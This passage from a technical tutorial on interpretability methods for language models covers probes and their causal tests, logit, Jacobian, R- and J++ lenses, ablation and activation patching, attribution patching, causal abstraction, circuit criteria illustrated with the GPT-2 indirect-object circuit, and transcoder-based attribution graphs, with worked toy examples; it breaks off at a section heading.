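This changes (1, 1) to (0, 1). The probe now does no better than chance, but the preference is still 2. The layer encodes whether the subject is a person, but the model does not use this information to choose between "has" and "have". The model might still use it to choose between "who" and "which".

An unchanged output is not enough to prove that a property is unused, however. Add a third number, x₃, that also records whether the subject is plural, and suppose the later layers compute

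preference = 2 · (x₂ + x₃), limited to the range from −2 to 2

For x = (1, 1, 1), the sum is 4, which the limit reduces to 2. A probe that reads plurality from x₂ alone is always right, but removing x₂ leaves the preference at 2, even though the model depends on plurality. A second probe, trained after the removal, would find the other copy in x₃. Removing both copies lowers the preference to 0.

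*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that, in real models, removing a single probe direction did not remove the property the probe had read, so the effect on the output did not show whether the models used that property. When the researchers removed enough directions that no new linear probe could recover the property, they found that the models did depend on it. They also found that the layer where a probe works best is not the layer where removing its direction does the most damage.

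*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, trained a probe to detect falsehood and removed the probe's direction on 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the true answer. This restored the true answer on none of the prompts, while removing the direction for the false answer's own token restored it on 11. However, the probe detected falsehood best about a third of the way through the model, and the removal covered a later band of layers, so falsehood may still affect the answer in earlier layers.

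Removing a property can also hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to that property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) therefore compares removing a property with removing an equal amount of random information. If removing part-of-speech information lowers a model's accuracy at predicting words from 60% to 40%, and a random removal lowers it to 42%, only 2 points of the drop are specific to parts of speech. Researchers can also add the property back and see whether performance recovers. Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the property to predict words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the test with removal methods meant to take out less unrelated information.

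A probe can rely on many features that the model doesn't use, even if it also picks up some that the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) decomposed a truth probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B into SAE features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's output. They conclude that the two kinds of feature can't be distinguished using the probe's weights alone.

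### The logit lens

Probes require labelled examples of a property that someone has thought of. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires neither. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W to the residual stream h in an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Neo and colleagues applied this lens to visual tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists other findings from such lenses: predictions improve gradually from layer to layer, and multilingual models pass through representations close to English before they produce text in another language.

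The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent "cat" with the same direction as the last layer. Suppose the unembedding directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog", but a middle layer represents "cat" as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers. Applied to that middle layer, the logit lens outputs "dog". In real models, it tends to work in late layers and produce nonsense in early ones.

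The tuned lens, a 2023 refinement, uses a correction for each layer, trained to make the lens's reading match the model's final prediction. It therefore predicts the answer well, but it tends not to show the intermediate steps that a researcher might want to see.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, bases the correction on cause and effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the residual stream in layer ℓ at position t changes the final layer at that position and every later one. These derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

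J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t), over all prompts and all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

In the example with the swapped numbers, J is the matrix that swaps them back, so J · (0, 1) = (1, 0) and the lens outputs "cat". If J changes nothing, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

Averaging across prompts separates a word from its use in any one prompt. If a prompt contains the instruction to answer "yes" when the animal is a cat, a push along the cat direction raises "yes" as well as "cat". If the push raises "yes" by 4 in one prompt out of 1,000 and "cat" by 1 in half of them, the average increase is 0.004 for "yes" and 0.5 for "cat". Including later positions also matters, because a model often represents a word long before writing it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from outside reviewers, notes that versions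 restricted to the current position are only slightly better than the logit lens on Anthropic's tests.

Computing J takes one backward pass per residual stream dimension for each prompt, so 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions would take about four million passes. The review reports that ten prompts work almost as well. Once J is computed, reading an activation takes a single matrix multiplication.

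Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed as predicted in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

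This is stronger evidence that the model uses the concept than a drop in accuracy would be, because damaging the model would rarely make it answer with the number of legs on an ant. The swap could still produce "6" directly if the "ant" direction contained some of the token "6". But swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and then works out the number of legs. The reviewer reproduced the main results on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in that model.

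To connect the lens to probes, the same researchers made a concept vector for each intermediate step by averaging activations, then split it into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-lens part at its original value.

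### Readable words without an effect

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages.

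The experiment shows that continuing the text does not depend on this particular encoding of the language at those positions. It does not show that the information is unused, because the model needs to represent the language in some form to write Spanish. The swap left the passage's Spanish tokens unchanged.

A lens can also miss information that the model uses. In another experiment, the model continued text with line breaks at about the right width, which requires some record of line length, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

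The J-lens can only produce single tokens, so it cannot directly express a concept that takes several words. Natural language autoencoders avoid this limit by describing activations in sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that J-lens readings are most informative in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. The survey also describes the logit lens as largely unsuitable for changing a model's behaviour, but the Minerva study found little difference between it and the J-lens. Removing plain unembedding directions restored the true answer in 12 of 25 prompts, and removing J-lens directions restored it in 13. The J-lens was clearly better for reading activations.

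The reviewer expects many false positives and recommends using the J-lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. That seems right, since the reading in the Spanish example is correct but would mislead anyone who used it to explain the continuation.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

In early layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes this to errors that accumulate as the derivatives pass backwards through many layers. The R-lens replaces ordinary derivatives with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, which it takes from *RelP*, the method that Arora and colleagues used to rank neurons. There are three changes to the backward pass:

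- It treats the number that layer normalisation divides by as a constant.
- It treats the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function as a constant multiplier.
- Where an MLP multiplies two quantities, it gives each half the relevance.

LRP, a technique for making heat maps, commonly uses the third rule for products such as x₁ · x₂. The rule is now also part of a tool for reading internal representations.

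For the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens shows "basketball" at the token "Jordan" in layer 4, while the J-lens shows it only in layer 20. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. So the R-lens's clearer readings generally correspond to something the model uses.

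The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models tested. The J-lens may also work poorly in small models. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner reports that the J-lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on tokens further ahead, which it should be good at. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

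Part of the noise comes from the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the size of the derivatives, and proposes leaving out the rest. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced in October, filters by type of activation instead. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate average Jacobian Jᵢ for each, and combines them:

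J⁺⁺ = Σᵢ wᵢ · Jᵢ

It also uses the R-lens rules. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a version with eight clusters. Training chooses the weights wᵢ so that the lens shows the known intermediate step in practice questions, such as "heart" for a prompt asking how many chambers are in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters that produce incoherent readings get small or negative weights.

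Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Unlike those two, it needs labelled examples, as a probe does. Its weights favour the kind of intermediate step that researchers already know how to write questions about, so good results on similar questions are weaker evidence that it will find a step nobody expected.

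## Testing what an internal component causes

The experiments with "spider" and "ant" changed one direction in an activation and recorded how the answer changed. The same approach works on any part of a network, such as an attention head, an MLP or a single neuron. Researchers replace the part's activation while the model runs, let the later layers recompute, and compare the output with that of a normal run.

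### Ablation

Ablation replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the current prompt:

effect of a component = output of the normal run − output with the component's activation replaced

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for plural subjects and 2 for singular ones. Setting it to 0 removes the difference between singular and plural, but also a constant amount that later layers may depend on. Replacing it with the mean, 2.5, removes only the difference, although the neuron never produces 2.5 on its own. Resampling uses values the neuron does produce, 2 or 3, but a single draw may equal the original, so researchers average over several. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra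 Effect*, took replacements from 15 other prompts and found large differences between them.

Ablating a component doesn't show which information in it mattered. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a component could make the model's answer wrong because the component represented the landmark, the language of the prompt, or the fact that the sentence is about a location.

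### Activation patching

Activation patching narrows this down by taking the replacement from a second prompt that differs in a chosen respect. Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The measure is

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

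Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching one attention head. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Then

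restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 75%

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can fail to reveal components that make the answer worse. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and the only other candidate is "John". A logit difference of −3 then gives "Mary" a probability of about 5%. A harmful patch that lowers the difference to −4 reduces the probability only to about 2%, while a patch that raises the difference to 1.5 increases the probability to about 82%.

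The result of patching also depends on the corrupted prompt. For the original prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the second name in the sentence. If Mary gives the drink instead, the right answer becomes "John", the first name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right answer also becomes "John", but it is still the second name. A head that only passes on the position of the repeated name, as some heads in GPT-2 small mainly do, could score highly with the first corrupted prompt and zero with the second. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to keep track of how the corrupted prompt differs from the original, because patching can only find components that respond to that difference.

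### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can copy a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. They can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the model needs the original activation to keep its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B each have an activation of 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Both components have to be active if the later layers multiply the two numbers, but either is enough if the later layers take the larger number.

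| Score of component A | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Copy its clean activation into the corrupted run | 0 | 1 |
| Copy its corrupted activation into the clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The input attribution methods also gave different results on this product function. Patching a component to break the answer corresponds to occlusion. With two components, the Shapley value of each is the average of its two patching results.

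The restored shares of different components need not sum to 100%. A late head's clean activation reflects what earlier components did in the clean run, so an early head and a late head that depends on it can each restore 75%. Path patching helps separate their effects by letting a patch affect only one chosen later component.

### Attribution patching

Patching all the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time takes more than 450,000 runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass, as *AtP* (2024) explains:

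estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the logit difference

For a patch into the corrupted run, the gradient also comes from that run. In the invented example, suppose the head's activation is a single number that is 2.0 higher in the clean run, and the gradient is 2.0. The estimate is their product, 4.0, while the true effect is 4.5, the rise from −3 to 1.5.

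Attribution patching is gradient times input applied to an activation inside the network, with the activation's value on the other prompt as the baseline instead of zero.

Integrated Gradients also works inside the network, where it averages the gradient as an activation moves from its corrupted to its clean value. The estimate above is 0.5 too low because the gradient changes over that path. If the gradient rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.5, it averages 2.25, and multiplying this by the activation's change of 2.0 gives the true 4.5. Arora and colleagues compute this average for individual neurons. They also use RelP, which multiplies the change in activation by a gradient computed with LRP rules. RelP was the best attribution method they tested on a public benchmark for finding circuits.

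The accuracy of attribution patching varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the method's estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task. The error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. Even so, it found 95% of the 20 most important heads.

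Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than to the patched component itself. They correct it with the second derivative H, the rate at which the gradient changes:

corrected effect = gradient · change + ½ · H · change²

In the example, the gradient rises by 0.5 over a change of 2.0, so H is 0.25 and the correction is ½ · 0.25 · 4 = 0.5. The method lowered the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in the easiest case, but only from 69% to 66% in the hardest. In one case it more than doubled the error, because the change in activation was too large for the formula to be accurate. Splitting the change into five steps solved that problem.

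Another remedy is to patch a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. This can work because many errors on a prompt have the same sign, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On Gemma 2 9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

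Such corrections may not be enough for every model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two kinds of patching in models that control robots. In π0.5, one of these models, the correlation between their results was only 0.09. For one kind of altered input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, while activation patching found a negative one. Attribution patching is useful for shortlisting components, but a claim about a particular component needs the exact test, activation patching.

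### One set of techniques, three targets

In their 2025 paper on unified attribution, Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution to inputs, to training data and to internal components all use the same techniques and differ mainly in their targets. Attribution to training data measures how much each training example contributed to an output. The simplest method is to delete one example, retrain the model and measure how the output changes.

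| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one part | occlusion | leave-one-out retraining | ablation, activation patching |
| Average over many subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use the gradient | gradient times input | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Combine gradients along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | Integrated Gradients on activations |
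| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

They conclude that researchers in each area could save effort by borrowing from the others, and later work supports this. In 2025 they listed no method for components that used second derivatives, although such methods existed for inputs and training data, and they suggested trying them. Zhang and Wang's correction uses second derivatives for components.

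Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching the activations at every position of one layer has the same effect as an input experiment that replaces the whole prompt, if the two prompts have the same length.

Zhang and colleagues also consider the objection that the three areas have different aims and benefit from developing separately. Mechanistic interpretability, for instance, tries to recover the algorithm a network uses. They reply that areas with separate aims can still share methods. But they acknowledge that sparse autoencoders do not fit their scheme, which covers ways of scoring parts rather than finding them. Scores also don't describe the algorithm. If a head restores 75% of the effect, it matters to the answer, but the score doesn't show what information the head carries.

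### Causal abstraction

Researchers can go beyond ranking components and use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They match each of the algorithm's intermediate variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of these variables always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

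The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the network's output after the patch. Researchers run the network on a base input and replace the matching part's activation with its value on a source input. They then make the same replacement in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two outputs agree.

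Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, stores S in a particular neuron, and then adds c. To test this, a researcher can run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), while replacing the neuron's value with the one it has on a source input, (4, 5, 9). If the hypothesis is right, the replacement value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the network outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the neuron instead stores b + c, the replacement value is 5 + 9 = 14, and the network outputs 1 + 14 = 15.

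The two versions of the network compute the same function, so only an experiment on their internals can distinguish them. A single interchange intervention is enough to do so, which supports the view that intervening on internals gives a different kind of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues are right that the technique is the same, but the target determines which hypotheses an experiment can rule out.

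Internal experiments can still seem to support several incompatible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this can happen because networks often contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. Suppose the network computes both a + b and b + c, adds the remaining number to each, and averages the two totals. Replacing the value of the neuron for a + b then gives (12 + 6) / 2 = 9, which matches neither simple algorithm. A high accuracy score also applies only to the input pairs that researchers tested, and a flexible enough method of matching variables to activations can fit an algorithm even to a network with random weights.

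### Unnatural activations

Patching can put a network into a state that no real input produces. The later layers then process activations that never occurred in training, and their response may be weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

Zhang and Nanda showed the problem with adding random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's key words, once a common way to corrupt prompts. Earlier researchers had used noise to locate factual recall in the early and middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak there with noise, but barely any when they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak was two to five times higher with noise. In GPT-2 small, noise also made an attention head that detects repeated names seem harmful in the task with John and Mary, although other evidence indicates that it helps. They suggest that the noise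 disrupts the head's normal attention to the earlier name.

Real prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a patched run combines one component's activation from the clean prompt with everything else from the corrupted one, a combination that may never occur naturally.

### Backup components

An ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 2 to the "Mary" logit. When a researcher ablates it, later layers change their outputs and add 1.4 back, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

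McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, later layers partly compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. They tested each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the source of such backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar partial recovery when many of the individual heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B are ablated,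 measured on a million tokens of ordinary text.

The head in the example has a direct effect of 2, which is its own term in the sum that makes up the logit, and its total effect is 0.6. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component that normally produces the answer or the ones that compensate for its loss should count as responsible. There is little reason to choose, because the direct effect measures what the head contributes in an ordinary run, while the total effect measures how far the logit would fall without it. A developer who wants to remove a behaviour needs the total effect, and may have to ablate the compensating components too. In early layers, the direct effect cannot replace ablation, because those layers affect the output almost entirely through later ones.

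### Patching part of an activation

An attention head's activation may carry several kinds of information, so researchers often replace only one direction in it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction whose replacement changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the direction DAS finds may play no part in the model's normal computation.

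They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. This matches the model's output for x = 5, even though the third neuron hasn't changed. The patch uses the variation in the first neuron to activate the second.

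Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for where the model encodes the position of the names in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching a whole MLP layer strengthened the original answer by 8%, but patching one trained direction in the same layer weakened it by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 14%. In the same check, the effect of a trained direction in the residual stream fell only from 141% to 128%.

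Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They show that the toy network's third neuron also fails the check, even though everyone agrees that this neuron determines the output. After the ignored part of its direction is removed, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They also argue that the trained MLP direction in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, too few to count as a successful explanation. Their objection to the check is sound, but it doesn't explain how one direction in an MLP can have a large effect when the whole MLP has almost none.

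Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation sum to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching the third neuron raises it by 4. These effects sum to 4, which matches the output's change from 1 to 5 when the whole activation is patched. A training objective that rewards larger effects tends to select the first direction without the second, whose effect normally cancels the first's.

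DAS usually has such an objective. In a typical case, a direction it found in a small language model moved the answer three times as far as patching the model's entire last state before the output. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to aim for the effect the network itself produces. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, but this comparison can miss a misleading direction if the place is badly chosen. In the toy network, the misleading direction has the same effect as patching all three neurons, and only patching the first two together, which has no effect, reveals the problem.

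## Circuits in language models

Activation patching tests whether a component matters to an answer. To explain how the model reaches the answer, researchers also need to know which components work together and what each passes on to the next. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, neurons or learned features, and whose edges are the connections through which one node affects another. A circuit is a part of this graph that produces a given behaviour.

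### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. All three use a score F, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong answer on a task. F(M) is the full model's score, and F(C) is the circuit's score when every node outside the circuit is set to its average activation.

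- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** for every set K of nodes in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- **Minimality:** for every node v in the circuit, there is a set K of other nodes such that F(C without K and v) differs clearly from F(C without K).

Suppose a model has two branches, A and B, and scores 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A circuit that contains only A scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3, so the circuit is not complete. A circuit with both branches is complete. It is also minimal, because removing either branch after the other is gone lowers the score from 3 to 0.

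Nobody can test every subset K of the nodes in a large circuit, because the number of subsets doubles with each added node. The completeness score in the study of neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B covers only the case where K is the whole circuit.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed these criteria for a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference across all cases was 3.56.

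The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
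| Induction heads | the second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | the last word | read this information and make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | the last word | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | the last word | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
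| Backup name movers | the last word | copy the name when the usual name movers are ablated |

The circuit therefore finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Further experiments supported the roles assigned to individual classes of heads. For instance, when the researchers applied a name mover's weights to the representation of a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The purpose of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

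The circuit scored 0.46 lower than the full model, reaching 87% of its performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though the effect of some was only about 1% of the original logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. The circuit and the model scored similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the full model's score.

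A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was more faithful than the full circuit, differing from the model by only 0.1. Someone who measured only faithfulness would have preferred it, even though it failed the completeness tests more easily.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that mislead the model. Since GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first are ablated.

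### Comparing methods for finding circuits

Researchers have since automated the search for circuits, usually by scoring every connection and keeping the highest-scoring ones. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on four tasks, including the one with John and Mary, and on models of up to 8 billion parameters. As in the study of neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, they measure faithfulness as the share of the model's score that the circuit keeps, relative to a fully ablated model. They point out that people use this number for two purposes. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, and a circuit without the negative name movers 5, that circuit's share is 1.25. This is good if the aim is to find whatever helps the model give the right answer, but a fault if the aim is to describe what the model does, because the negative heads are part of that. MIB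 therefore averages both the share, where higher is better, and its distance from 1, where lower is better, over circuits of many sizes.

The best method overall was a version of attribution patching that scores connections with Integrated Gradients. On the indirect-object task in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B, its average distance from 1 was 0.02, compared with 0.49 for patching every connection exactly and 0.72 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method did worse because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. On the harder questions of a school science test, the smallest distance any method achieved in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18.

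In a 2025 competition based on this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

### Transcoders and replacement models

The indirect-object circuit describes attention heads and leaves out most of what the MLPs do. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, break the MLPs down into features and take the attention patterns as given.

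Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which restores the activation it receives, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output, again with a few active features from a large dictionary. It can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

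a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream in layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of the MLP's output y_ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared error ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features. About 235 of them are active on a typical token.

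Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to the copy, which contain the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ. They also freeze the attention patterns and the layer normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. The corrected copy then reproduces every activation and logit exactly. This match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes would guarantee it even for a useless transcoder.

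### How to read an attribution graph

With these parts frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Everything between two features is multiplication and addition, so one number describes how much a source feature s contributes directly to a target feature t:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight of the edge from s to t is the sum of the contributions along all direct paths between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weights of all edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold is applied.

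For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a "Texas" feature might have an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.375 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" (the numbers here are invented). The edge between them is the product, 1.5. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.0 and an error node 0.5, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 3.0. This exceeds an assumed threshold of 1, so the feature's activation is 3.0. Suppressing "Texas" should lower that activation to 1.5, which a researcher can check in the real model.

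A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so software removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. Influence includes indirect routes. If one feature supplies 60% of the input to a second, and the second supplies 50% of the input to the logit, the first has an influence of 0.3 by that route. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, they can combine three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts if only its first letter matters for the prompt.

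### The comparison with LIME

An attribution graph and LIME both give a linear account of what a model does near one input. Both also depend on units that the analyst supplies, which are patches of pixels for LIME and a trained dictionary for the graph. Ameisen and colleagues compare their corrected copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it further away. A graph for the Dallas prompt is therefore weak evidence about other prompts, and its edges may be inaccurate for large changes even on that prompt.

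Despite this likeness, the graph does more than score inputs. Its edges come from the network's internal weights and activations, so they can differ between two networks that compute the same function in different ways, which LIME can't distinguish. The graph also describes steps between the input and the output, such as "Texas", and researchers can test those steps by changing them. The graph as a whole is not linear in the input, because features between the input and the output can drop below their thresholds.

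Layer-wise relevance propagation is a closer relative than LIME, since some of its versions for transformers also treat attention weights and normalisation as constants.

### Recalling a capital and planning a rhyme

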